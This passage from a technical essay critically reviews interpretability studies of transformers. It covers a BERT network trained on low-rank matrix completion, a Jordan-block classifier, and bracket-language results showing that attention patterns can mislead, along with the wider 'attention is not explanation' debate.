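The change is consistent with the idea that BERT's advantage came from information about the rank, but most of this sweep can't support it. From rank 4 upwards, a 7 × 7 matrix has more free parameters than visible entries on average, so hardly any mask has a unique completion and every sensible method has a large error. Two methods that both do badly because they lack information will get similar scores even if they work differently.

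Rank 1 is more useful because the rank-2 formula, x = c A⁻¹ b, needs an invertible 2 × 2 block, which a rank-1 matrix doesn't have. The determinant of every 2 × 2 block is zero before rounding and a tiny, more or less random number afterward. A network that applied the formula literally would divide by that number and produce nonsense. BERT is probably not doing this division, since its error on other ranks was close to that of nuclear norm minimization, which handles rank-1 matrices without difficulty. A method that allows for rounding, such as the posterior mean, would also avoid the problem.

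Similar errors are weak evidence that two algorithms are the same. In the 2 × 2 example with a correct answer of 6, nuclear norm minimization returns 1, for a squared error of 25. A method that returned 11 would have the same error. If two methods have the same MSE but their mistakes are unrelated, the average squared difference between their outputs is twice that MSE, whereas it would be zero if they were the same algorithm. Testing whether they are the same requires comparing the two completed matrices entry by entry, rather than comparing error curves.

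At rank 2, BERT's outputs clearly differ from the nuclear norm solution. If BERT computed that solution at other ranks, it would have to detect the rank and switch methods, which nothing in its training would have rewarded.

### Fewer rows and fewer columns

The researchers also varied the shape of the test matrices, with 2 to 7 rows in one sweep and 2 to 7 columns in the other. They could hardly have used more than seven with this network, because the position embeddings for tokens after the 49th were untrained.

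Some of these matrices also can't be completed uniquely. With two rows and seven columns, every matrix has rank 2 or less, so knowing the rank adds no information and the visible entries don't determine the hidden ones. With three rows, there are 16 free parameters but only about 15 visible entries. A unique answer becomes possible only at four rows, where there are 18 free parameters and about 20 visible entries.

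The two shape sweeps nonetheless make the cleanest comparison in the paper. Transposing a seven-by-five matrix gives a five-by-seven matrix, and under random masking the two are equally hard to complete, so any difference in BERT's error between them must come from BERT. Its error stayed close to that of nuclear norm minimization when the matrices had fewer rows, but was worse when they had fewer columns.

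The reason is the order in which the network receives the entries, which Gopalani and colleagues illustrate in their slides by writing out a small matrix as a single row of numbers. In a matrix with m columns, the entry in row i and column j becomes token number

(i − 1)m + j.

Removing the bottom rows cuts the end off this sequence and leaves every other entry with its usual number. Removing columns changes m, so every entry after the first row gets a different number. With five columns, the entries of the first column become tokens 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, 26 and 31. In the 7 × 7 matrices the network trained on, those tokens belonged to columns 1, 6, 4, 2, 7, 5 and 3, so one column is now spread across all seven columns the network learned. In effect, the network receives a 5 × 7 matrix with its entries in the wrong places, which will rarely have rank 2.

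The position embeddings confirm that the network tracks columns. Gopalani and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that arranges long vectors on a flat page so that similar ones end up close together. From step 20,000 on, after the sudden drop, positions in the same column tended to form clusters. The researchers also shuffled the finished network's position embeddings. The error on masked entries rose to 0.57, more than twice the 0.22 that predicting zeros would give, while the error on visible entries stayed very small. With the wrong positions, the network still fills in masked entries by combining other entries, but it combines the wrong ones.

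The column result therefore doesn't exclude a general completion rule. The network could have a good rule for combining entries that share a row or column, but rely on a fixed list of which positions those are. The sweep shows that the network as a whole depends on having seven columns, but not whether the attention layers do. Leaving the two missing columns in place and filling them with mask tokens would keep the layout intact.

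For the same reason, the good result with fewer rows is weaker evidence for a general rule than it might seem. A matrix with five rows is nearly the same as a 7 × 7 matrix with its last two rows hidden, and the network can treat it as one.

### Other distributions of entries

Earlier work had shown that the choice of training matrices can greatly affect which other matrices a transformer works on. In *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021), François Charton trained transformers on nine problems, including finding a matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Networks trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution also worked on other classes of matrices. *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022) reports that, in experiments on inverting symmetric matrices, networks trained on positive matrices worked only on positive matrices.

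The tests on BERT changed the matrices less, because the size and rank stayed the same and the factors were still centered on zero. Besides the Laplace test, Gopalani and colleagues tried factors from a normal distribution with variance 0.25. The loss over 1,024 matrices was about 0.004, the same as on the training distribution. But the entries are smaller here, so filling the gaps with zeros would give a loss of only 0.0375. The network's loss is about 11% of that, compared with 6% on the training distribution and 21% on the Laplace test.

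Part of this excess may be unrelated to completion. The training entries all lay between −2 and 2, so the network was not trained on tokens outside that range. With these normal factors, about one entry in 3,000 falls outside it, so about one matrix in 60 contains such an entry. If the network returned something near zero for an unfamiliar token, these few entries would add about 0.001 to the loss, a quarter of the total. To change the distribution without this side effect, an experimenter has to keep the entries within the range of trained tokens.

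They also trained a new network on factors from a normal distribution with variance 1, and report a final loss of about 0.0056, which they call similar to the result for uniform factors. But the scale is very different, because the entries now have a variance of 2. Predicting all zeros would give a loss of 0.6, and the reported loss would be under 1% of that. This is suspiciously low, because rows and columns with fewer than two visible entries should alone add about 0.007 to the loss on average, which no network can avoid. Either the final batch of matrices happened to be easy, or the factors were smaller than stated. In both cases, the loss doesn't show which distribution the network handles better.

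### A claim of dimension-independent logic

None of the BERT sweeps goes beyond the sizes used in training, but a more recent study of a different matrix problem does. In *An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix*, Trojanowski and Wojtylak (2026) trained a network to find the size of the largest Jordan block near a given matrix. A Jordan block is a square matrix with one number repeated down the diagonal, ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A change of coordinates turns any square matrix into a collection of such blocks, and their sizes affect how stable a system described by the matrix is.

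They reduce the problem to matrices whose blocks all have zeros on the diagonal. Some power of such a matrix is zero, and the first power that is zero gives the size of the largest block. For example, a 3 × 3 block has a nonzero square and a cube of zero. The ranks of the successive powers give the sizes of the other blocks. Noise makes the task hard because a small disturbance keeps the powers from being exactly zero, so someone has to judge which of them should have been zero.

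The network receives the matrix A and its powers up to A^d, where d is the number of rows. An encoder, a small neural network, compresses each power to 32 numbers. A two-layer transformer processes the resulting sequence, and a classifier turns the output into a block size. All matrix sizes share the same transformer, but each has its own encoder and classifier.

Trojanowski and Wojtylak first trained all the parts together on sizes 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 28. They then froze the transformer and trained a new encoder and classifier for each additional size, including 33 and 35. The table shows how often the network found the right block size. The last three lines come from a separate test, in which they padded a smaller matrix with rows and columns of zeros to fit a larger encoder.

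| Matrix size | Transformer trained at the encoder's size | Accuracy, noise 0.001 to 0.01 | Accuracy, noise 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes | 99.3% | 89.7% |
| 28 | Yes | 99.2% | 89.2% |
| 19 | No | 90.5% | 75.0% |
| 25 | No | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| 33 | No | 94.6% | 76.7% |
| 35 | No | 94.7% | 78.4% |
| 16, padded to 19 | No | 80.1% | 50.7% |
| 27, padded to 28 | Yes | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| 29, padded to 33 | No | 94.1% | 54.9% |

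Trojanowski and Wojtylak take the accuracy at sizes 33 and 35 as a sign that the transformer has learned a "dimension-agnostic mathematical logic" instead of patterns for particular sizes. The results support this in one respect, since the network did no worse on these sizes, which lie outside the range of the first training phase, than on 19 and 25, which lie inside it.

But this is much closer to varying the matrix size in training than to varying it only in testing. By the paper's parameter counts, the encoder and classifier for size 33 have about 185,000 parameters, and the frozen transformer has about 25,000. Nearly nine tenths of the network was therefore trained on matrices of the same size as the test matrices. The new encoder could learn to produce outputs that the old transformer was able to use.

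The study's look inside the network suggests that the shared transformer may need to do little. In the noiseless case, when a power of the matrix is zero, the encoder's output for it is also close to zero, and the transformer attends most to the first zero power and those after it. So the encoder, which is specific to one matrix size, does much of the recognition of zero matrices, and the transformer then has to find where a sequence of vectors drops to zero. That task doesn't depend on the size of the matrices and is much simpler than "logic governing the Jordan structure".

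A useful control, which the paper does not report, would be to freeze a transformer with random weights, train a new encoder and classifier for size 33 around it, and compare the accuracy. If the random version came close to 94.6%, that would mean the first training phase had taught the transformer little that carried over.

The padding test comes closest to a test sweep because it involves no retraining, and its results are mixed. At the higher noise level, accuracy with the size-33 encoder fell from 76.7% on full matrices to 54.9% on padded ones. With the size-28 encoder it fell only from 89.2% to 85.5%, but those padded matrices had just one extra row and column, and the transformer had trained at size 28. Padding can fit a smaller matrix into a larger encoder, but it can't show how the network would handle a matrix larger than any it was built for.

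Someone could run the same kind of experiment on the matrix completion network by freezing BERT's attention layers and MLPs and training new position embeddings for matrices with five columns. If the masked error fell to that of a network trained on five columns from the start, the frozen layers would contain a way of combining entries that doesn't depend on the number of columns. If the error stayed high, the seven-column layout would be built into the attention layers too.

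## Attention heads in the matrix completion network

Outputs alone can't show how a network computes them, so the natural next step is to examine the attention heads, which move information between entries. The BERT network for 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 has 32 heads, eight in each of its four layers. The input has 49 positions, so each head's attention pattern is a 49 × 49 table of weights, which Gopalani and colleagues plot as an image.

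### Rows, columns and single entries

The images show no readable structure on the plateau, at step 4,000, but many do by the end of training. For token 10, the entry in row 2 and column 3, some heads concentrate the attention weight on tokens 8 to 14, which make up row 2. Others concentrate it on tokens 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, 38 and 45, which make up column 3. A few heads in the last layer put most of the weight on token 10 itself. Gopalani and colleagues call these row heads, column heads and identity heads. A 12-layer network with a single head per layer developed similar patterns.

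At least eleven of the 32 heads fit none of these descriptions, and six of the eleven are in the first layer.

The images are averages over many matrices, each with its own random mask. They show where a head's weight usually falls, but not how it depends on which entries are visible. Gopalani and colleagues therefore used the same mask for every input and averaged only over the matrix values. In their main example, the mask leaves only one entry visible in some rows.

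With the mask fixed, seven column heads in layers 2 and 3 gave no weight to the masked rows. Two other heads in layer 3 put weight only on the one visible entry of each sparse row. Gopalani and colleagues group these nine as "mask-ignore" heads. Another three heads, one in each of layers 2, 3 and 4, were active mainly in the sparse rows, where they also put their weight on the visible entry. Two identity heads in the last layer also put their weight on the visible entry in those rows, but elsewhere kept their weight close to the entry itself. Six heads in the first layer concentrated on the middle row of the matrix and a few other entries, whatever the mask. They suggest that these six heads prepare the token and position information for later layers.

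Averaging can hide a head's pattern. The third head in layer 3 had no recognizable pattern under random masks, but with the mask fixed, it was one of the seven column heads.

With this mask, the finer types partly describe what the heads do on rare rows that have no definite answer. At rank 2, no method can recover a row from one visible entry, and only about 0.4% of the rows in the training data have just one. A single visible entry also makes it impossible to tell whether a head selects that particular entry or would spread its weight over all the visible ones.

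Three more heads in layer 2 attended to the same column regardless of the query's row. This was column 6 under one mask and column 2 under another, in each case the column with the longest unbroken run of visible entries. Gopalani and colleagues suspect that the network uses this information to compute masked entries.

Two masks are limited evidence, and "the column with the most visible entries" may describe these heads equally well. Reordering the rows breaks up an unbroken run without changing the completion problem, so a good method would not rely on the run. A well-filled column is still useful. At rank 1, a fully visible column gives the size of every row relative to the others, and at rank 2, two such columns serve the equivalent purpose. A mask with four adjacent visible entries in one column and five scattered ones in another could distinguish the two descriptions.

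### Larger matrices

Gopalani and colleagues also published images of the attention patterns in 12-layer networks with 12 heads per layer, for 12 × 12 matrices of rank 3 and 15 × 15 matrices of rank 4. They don't sort these heads into types or ablate any of them, so the evidence at these sizes is only visual.

A simple measurement would be the share of each head's attention weight that falls on the query's own row and column. Uniform attention would put 27% of the weight there in a 7 × 7 matrix and 13% in a 15 × 15 matrix, so the same share would mean a stronger preference for those entries in the larger matrix.

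The rank could also change what the heads have to do. At rank 2, the exact formula x = c A⁻¹ b uses eight visible entries, and four of them are in the same row or column as the missing entry. At rank 4, it uses 24, and only eight are. Row and column heads need two steps to move information from the other 16 to the missing entry, so higher ranks may need more heads that relay information. Counting the head types at each rank would test this.

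### Forcing heads to weight every position equally

An attention pattern shows where a head gets its information, but later layers might not use that information. Uniform ablation tests whether they do by replacing the learned attention weights with 1/49 for every position. The table compares its effect with those of two other interventions, each averaged over 256 matrices.

| Network | Intervention | Error on visible entries | Error on masked entries |
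|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | None | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | All heads uniform | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Attention weights from step 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000 | None | 0.00009 | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000 | All heads uniform | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000 | Attention weights from step 4,000 | 0.00095 | Not reported |
| Step 50,000 | Position embeddings shuffled | 0.00024 | 0.5687 |

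Uniform ablation changes almost nothing before the drop, but afterward it raises the masked error to about 0.22, the error from guessing zero everywhere. If the ablated network's outputs were unrelated to the true entries, the error would be 0.222 plus the outputs' mean square, so the outputs must be close to zero.

Without its attention patterns, the network still mostly copies visible entries, but less accurately. The error on these entries rises about fortyfold, which takes the typical mistake from 0.01 to 0.06, while a typical entry has a size of about 0.47.

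Gopalani and colleagues acknowledge that forcing uniform weights may produce hidden states unlike any that the later layers received in training, and that the network might fail for that reason alone. The near-zero outputs are some evidence against this explanation, because badly disrupted hidden states would more likely produce erratic outputs than small ones. But the network might also output values near zero whenever its hidden states differ from those in training.

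They also ablated the groups of heads separately. The error without ablation varies in the next table because each group had its own test batch.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Masked error before | Masked error after | Total loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-ignore heads | 9 | 0.0142 | 0.1885 | 13.3 |
| First-layer heads with a fixed pattern | 6 | 0.0157 | 0.1038 | 6.5 |
| Heads on the longest visible column | 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0370 | 2.3 |
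| Heads active mainly in sparse rows | 3 | 0.0117 | 0.0245 | 2.1 |
| Identity heads in the last layer | 2 | 0.0150 | 0.0260 | 1.8 |
| Heads with no clear pattern on average | 5 | 0.0143 | 0.0158 | 1.1 |

Ablating the mask-ignore heads hurts performance most, but they are also the largest group, with nine of the 16 heads in layers 2 and 3. The paper doesn't report a control that ablates random sets of nine heads, which would show how much of the effect comes from the number of heads alone. The best available comparison is the last group, which has five heads. Ablating them hurts performance much less than ablating the three longest-column heads.

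Ablating each of the first five groups separately increases masked error by a total of about 0.31, but ablating all 32 heads at once increases it by only about 0.21. The groups therefore can't contribute independently to the accuracy. For example, the first-layer heads might prepare information that the mask-ignore heads use, in which case ablating either group would break the same calculation.

Naming a head after its attention pattern can be misleading. Gopalani and colleagues call the two identity heads "observed-copy" heads, but about 95% of the extra loss from ablating them comes from masked entries.

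### Transplanted weights and shuffled positions

A head's query and key weights determine its attention pattern, and its value weights determine what information it passes on. When Gopalani and colleagues copied all three from the finished network into the network at step 4,000, the masked error barely changed. They take this as further evidence that attention has little effect on the output at that stage.

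Another possible explanation involves the position embeddings. The finished attention weights use them to identify rows and columns, but the embeddings only begin to cluster by column after the drop, so the transplanted heads probably can't attend to the right entries at step 4,000. The transplant also made the error on visible entries about 15 times larger, so changing the attention weights does affect the output but doesn't improve it.

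In the reverse test, the finished network still copied visible entries fairly well when given the early attention weights. This agrees with the uniform ablation, but the paper reports only the error on visible entries, so the test doesn't show how the swap affects completion.

The GPT that Gopalani and colleagues trained on the same task does need attention to copy, and its heads changed when it learned to copy. Before the drop, heads in the second layer attended to the token separating input from output. Afterward, heads in the first layer attended from each output position to the matching input position.

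Shuffling BERT's position embeddings makes the heads draw on the wrong entries, and the masked error is then 0.57. If the outputs are unrelated to the true entries, their mean square must be about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for real entries, so the network fills the gaps with numbers that are too large on average. An exact completion formula would also tend to do this on a scrambled matrix, because it would sometimes divide by a small number. But a network can produce large errors on unfamiliar inputs for many reasons.

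### Patching between a matrix and its negative

To avoid hidden states unlike those in training, Gopalani and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from another input. They ran the network on a matrix X and stored the output of every attention head. Then they ran it on −X, the same matrix with every sign reversed, and replaced each head's output with the stored one. Reversing the signs doesn't change the rank, and −X is as likely as X to occur in training, so the stored outputs resemble those the network produced in training.

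At masked positions, the patched network returned the entries of X, although its input was −X. The error was about 0.014 measured against X and 0.81 against −X. Gopalani and colleagues conclude that the attention heads are causally relevant to the masked entries.

That conclusion is correct, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently. *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) explains that the MLPs and normalization steps process each position separately. A masked position starts with the mask token and its position embedding, which are the same for X and −X if the same entries are hidden. In the first layer, it then receives the stored attention output from X, so its MLP gets the same input as it did for X and produces the same output. The same happens in every later layer, so the network must give exactly the same answer at masked positions as it gave for X.

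This would also be true of an untrained transformer, though its answers would be poor. The 0.014 is the network's ordinary masked error. The 0.81 is also about as expected, since a perfect copy of X would differ from −X by 2X, giving an error of 4 × 0.222, or about 0.89.

Patching all the heads at once confirms that the information needed for masked entries passes through attention, which the architecture already implies, but gives no evidence about what the network computes from that information. Patching one group at a time would be more informative, because the architecture doesn't determine the result. If patching only the nine mask-ignore heads moved the output most of the way to X, those heads would carry most of the relevant information about the entries' signs. Tracing information about the entries' magnitudes would require a second matrix that differs from X in those magnitudes,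 not just their signs.

### Why row and column heads fit many algorithms

In the 2 × 2 example with a, b and c visible and the last entry missing, row and column heads can bring all three values to the missing entry in two layers. In the first layer, a column head copies a to the position of c. In the second, a row head brings both a and c to the missing entry, while a column head brings b. An MLP could then approximate bc/a, but the same attention pattern would also support quite different calculations.

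Suppose that a network keeps a list of r numbers u_i for each row and v_j for each column, and predicts each entry as the product u_i · v_j. Alternating minimization, which Jain, Netrapalli and Sanghavi (2012), in *Low-rank Matrix Completion using Alternating Minimization*, describe as finding the best U and then the best V, updates a row by

u_i ← (Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_j x_ij v_j.

Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, updates it by

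u_i ← u_i + η Σ_j (x_ij − u_i · v_j) v_j,

where η is a small step size. Both sums run over the visible entries of row i, and the updates for v_j use the visible entries of column j in the same way. The two methods therefore need the same attention pattern. What distinguishes them is the arithmetic they do with the collected values, and an image of attention weights doesn't show that.

Heads that ignore masked entries fit the alternating least squares formulas well. *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* (Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2014) points out that each alternating step splits into a separate regression for every row or column, using only the observed entries.

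The same attention pattern also fits nuclear norm minimization. A matrix can be written as a product of two factors in many ways, and Hastie and colleagues use the fact that its nuclear norm is the smallest possible value of

½ (sum of squares of the first factor + sum of squares of the second).

Alternating row and column regressions, with a penalty on large factors, can also solve a regularized version of nuclear norm minimization. They give the same answer as the usual version if the factors have enough columns and the alternating steps reach the true minimum. BERT's outputs rule out nuclear norm minimization, but its attention patterns alone could not.

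Mask-ignore heads do not necessarily rule out methods that repeatedly fill the gaps with their current estimates. Hastie and colleagues describe one such method, softImpute, and rewrite its filled-in matrix as the errors on the visible entries plus the current low-rank estimate. In that form, the only individual entries the method needs are the visible ones, because the factors of the low-rank estimate hold everything else.

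The head types reflect a symmetry of the problem. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix reorders the correct answer in the same way. Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018) proved in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets* that an ordinary neural network layer with this property can have only four distinct connection weights, apart from a constant. For each entry, one weight applies to the entry itself, one to the other entries in its row, one to the other entries in its column and one to all remaining entries. The first three correspond to the identity, row and column heads. When entries are missing, their layer averages only over the visible ones, as a mask-ignore head approximately does.

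The theorem doesn't apply directly to attention, whose weights change with the input, and nothing in BERT's design imposes the symmetry. The patterns are therefore evidence that BERT learned the layout of a matrix from examples, but they are poor evidence of which completion method it uses. Hartford and colleagues built two different completion networks from the same kind of layer. One predicts the missing entries directly, and the other first compresses the matrix into row and column factors.

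A network can even have these patterns without having learned anything. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a transformer that fills gaps in tables such as film ratings and economic data. In each of its eight blocks, every entry attends first within its row and then within its column, so an untrained MatrixFormer would show clear row and column patterns while producing useless predictions.

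The arrangement of BERT's heads across layers is slightly more informative. Strict alternating minimization updates all the rows and then all the columns, which suggests layers of row heads alternating with layers of column heads. In BERT, layers 2 and 3 each contain both kinds, which is closer to a method that updates both factors together. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) says gradient-based solvers typically work this way. Depth is also a constraint, because Arora notes that a transformer can move information only once per layer, however many heads each layer contains. If a full alternating round takes two layers, BERT can complete at most two rounds. In the 2 × 2 example, two rounds left the simple version of the method well short of the answer.

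Neither observation rules out a faster variant of alternating minimization, or a network that does part of a row update and part of a column update in the same layer. The overview also reports that alternating minimization tends to do better than nuclear norm minimization, especially when the rank is small compared with the matrix size, so BERT's lower error is also consistent with alternating minimization.

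Identifying the algorithm would require knowing what information the heads pass on and what the MLPs do with it. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) report an explicit update rule for a different network, with a simpler form of attention, built for a related completion task. For BERT, Gopalani and colleagues leave a mathematical formulation of the algorithm for masked entries to future work.

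## Bracket languages: readable attention patterns that mislead

Row and column heads look like parts of a completion algorithm, but several different algorithms would need them, so an attention pattern is limited evidence of which algorithm a network uses. This is easier to establish on a task simple enough for proofs. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses bracket matching. It calls methods "myopic" if they examine one component of a network at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix.

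### Matching brackets with a stack

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings of brackets. For example, the language with round and curly brackets includes "({})" but not "({)}". The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A bounded Dyck language limits this depth. The main experiments used two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4. The network reads a string from left to right and predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

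The textbook method uses a stack, a list whose items you add and remove only at the end. Each opening bracket is added to the stack, and each closing bracket removes the last one. After "({}", the stack holds only "(", so ")" may come next and "}" may not. We might expect a transformer that worked this way to attend, at each position, to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2020) found such stack-like patterns in trained networks, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether these patterns are typical.

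### What an accurate network must satisfy

The proofs concern a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This restriction strengthens the result, because a less restricted first layer would allow even more solutions.

The second layer multiplies the value vector of each bracket so far by its attention weight and adds up the results. The network then rescales the sum to a fixed length and passes it to an MLP, together with the first-layer vector of the latest bracket.

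A matched pair has no effect on what may follow, so the contributions of its two brackets ought to cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that they must cancel in a network that predicts perfectly at every length. For example, the next closing bracket has to be ")" after "({}{}{}" and "}" after "{{}{}{}". If every "{}" left a small remainder, then with enough pairs the remainders would far outweigh the contribution of the first bracket, and the two sums would be almost identical after rescaling. Because the latest bracket is the same in both strings, the MLP would receive nearly the same input for each and couldn't give different answers.

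Cancellation means that

w_open v_open + w_close v_close = 0,

where w stands for the attention weights and v for the value vectors. The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. Those lengths don't depend on which position computes the attention. So the ratio w_open/w_close has to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, apart from those that bring the depth back to zero. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. A pair could have weights of 0.3 and 0.1 if the closing bracket's value vector is three times as long, or 0.2 and 0.2 if the lengths are equal.

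Conversely, if no first-layer vector is a combination of the others, any attention weights that meet the condition can be part of a perfect network, given suitable value vectors and a large enough MLP. The condition doesn't restrict how attention divides among the unmatched brackets, which is where you would look for a stack.

Even uniform attention qualifies, with a ratio of 1 everywhere. The network can then keep a counter for each combination of bracket type and depth, so two types and four depths need eight counters. An opening bracket adds 1 to its counter, and its closing partner subtracts 1. After "({}", only the counter for a round bracket at depth 1 is above zero. The latest bracket's vector gives the current depth, and the MLP finds which counter at that depth is still positive. The first layer can also compute depth with uniform attention, but it needs a start token because averaging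 alone gives the same result for "(" and "((". Wen and colleagues report over 99% accuracy for networks with attention fixed at uniform.

The counters hold the same information as the stack. Someone who saw only the flat attention pattern might wrongly conclude that this network ignores nesting.

A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly perfect. In these networks, a matched pair may leave something behind, but the amount must shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length of the strings. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4, and opening and closing brackets equally likely, the theorem applies only to strings longer than 32 brackets, and at length 33 the loss must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The loss must be this small because the proof depends on good predictions even on the rarest strings. The theorem doesn't cover the training strings in the experiments, which had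 fewer than 28 brackets.

Wen and colleagues also prove a similar result for weight matrices. Setting selected weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any smaller transformer. Two networks that do different things can therefore share an identical weight matrix, because the difference can come from their other layers.

### What trained networks learned

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favors stack-like solutions even though others exist, using two-layer networks with one head per layer. All of the networks predicted the last closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

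The researchers also measured how much the patterns varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pair of networks, they summed the squared differences between all attention weights. The first three lines of the table use one string of 16 brackets, and the others use random strings of 19 brackets and a slightly different architecture.

| Network | Layer | Average variation | Variation between random patterns |
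|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, with position embeddings | 2 | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, without position embeddings | 2 | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 2 | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Two or three layers | 1 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 3.33 |
| Two or three layers | 2 | 5.1 to 9.3 | 3.33 |
| Three layers | 3 | 23.6 to 25.7 | 3.33 |

Wen and colleagues take the values near 2.85 as a sign that the patterns differ almost as much as random ones. But the random patterns are fairly flat, so patterns can differ by much more than this baseline. Two networks that put all their weight on different brackets could differ by up to 2 at almost every position, or about 30 in total over 16 brackets. The larger values in the lower half of the table are stronger evidence that patterns vary.

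The third line complicates this because, in the setting closest to the theory, networks with different starting weights learned nearly the same pattern. Different learning rates and first-layer vectors did produce different patterns there, so the pattern can vary, but it varied less across training runs than the theorem allows.

Despite their high accuracy, these networks also may not all have learned a correct algorithm. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. So some of the variety in their attention patterns may come from different imperfect methods, rather than from one method that allows many patterns. The theorem shows that one method can produce many patterns, which the experiments alone do not establish.

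Wen and colleagues used the balance condition in training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever putting matched pairs in front of a string changed the network's predictions for that string. This reduced violations of the condition and improved accuracy on long strings. Among normally trained networks, those with larger violations tended to do worse on long strings, although this correlation disappeared when the researchers used incomplete strings. The balance condition, which is derived from the task, was therefore a better guide to behavior beyond the training lengths than stack-like attention was.

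### Copying while attending to closing brackets

A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Proposition 1 in the paper states that, for any attention patterns across a transformer's layers, some choice of output weights makes the output zero for every input. The proof sets those weights to zero. The attention patterns can then match a stack perfectly and have no effect on the output. Nobody would train a network to output zero, so this shows only that a readable pattern doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it.

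Wen and colleagues trained networks to copy strings of brackets. A one-layer network copied with over 90% accuracy while it seemed to attend only to closing brackets. In a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer focused on two particular kinds of bracket, another on closing brackets, and the last avoided one kind. Copying doesn't require checking which pairs are complete, but someone who saw these patterns without knowing the task might guess that the network was doing that. In another four-layer network, some patterns focused on closing brackets and others on the current position, which does help with copying.

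Wen and colleagues suggest that residual connections make this possible. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a token's own vector can reach the end of the network without going through attention. They mention the MLPs and value matrices as other possible routes, but don't test which one the networks used. The matrix completion network offers some support, because at step 4,000 it copied visible entries just as well when every head had uniform attention weights.

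### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers working on text had already disagreed about the same question. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a trained network's own but left its output almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argued that if a classifier makes the same prediction when its attention moves to quite different words, the original weights cannot be singled out as the explanation. But they acknowledged that a text can contain several sufficient reasons for the same prediction, in which case both sets of weights might be valid explanations.

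Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained network computes its attention from its input and may be unable to produce the alternative weights. They therefore trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This is a fairer test because a working model has to produce the alternative weights.

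Such models exist for some text classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also tried the method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it did not produce different attention. This suggests that results from classification may not carry over, though alternatives could still exist for those two tasks.

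*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason for some of the ambiguity. If there are more tokens than numbers in each value vector, the value vectors can't all be independent, so some changes to the weights don't change the head's output. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, 0 and −1, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 0, and nothing later in the network can depend on which of them the head used.

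Attention weights must also be positive and sum to one. Brunner and colleagues show that alternative weights still exist in general if the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by at least two. When nearly all the weight is on one token, the weights can change only a little because the others can't fall below zero, so sharply focused heads are less ambiguous than diffuse ones.

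For matrix completion, the ambiguity therefore depends on the network's width and the size of the matrix. With eight heads and hidden states of 256 numbers, each value vector has 32 numbers. A 7 × 7 matrix has 49 positions, which leaves at least 49 − 32 − 1 = 16 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without changing its output. With hidden states of 768 numbers, each value vector has 96, and the attention patterns for that matrix may be unique. But a 15 × 15 matrix has 225 positions, so even at that width there would be at least 128 independent ways. An image of attention on a large matrix can therefore be less informative than one on a small matrix.

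*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. It points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only how weights combine with values, not how the network generates the weights from queries and keys. Short key vectors limit which patterns a head can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the mathematical alternatives.

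Another response is to subtract the component of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues do this and call the remainder effective attention. In a BERT model trained on language, the subtraction removed a large peak of attention on a separator token in the middle layers. Earlier researchers had suspected that this peak did nothing. The remaining weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are harder to read as shares of attention.

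Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, correct part of this with what they call efficient attention. Its weights still sum to one, and any two attention patterns that give the same output have the same efficient attention. In the example with values 1, 0 and −1, both sets of weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). On four text datasets, replacing the original weights with the efficient ones hardly changed the predictions. The networks had a single attention layer between an encoder and a decoder, so the experiments did not test full transformers.

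Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which is false. With the same three values, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) become approximately (0.76, 0.33, −0.09). The uniqueness result still holds, but it is less informative than it seems. Once the value vectors are known, efficient attention and the head's output can each be calculated from the other, so efficient attention adds no information to the output and doesn't show how the rest of the network uses it.

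### Patterns, interventions and algorithms

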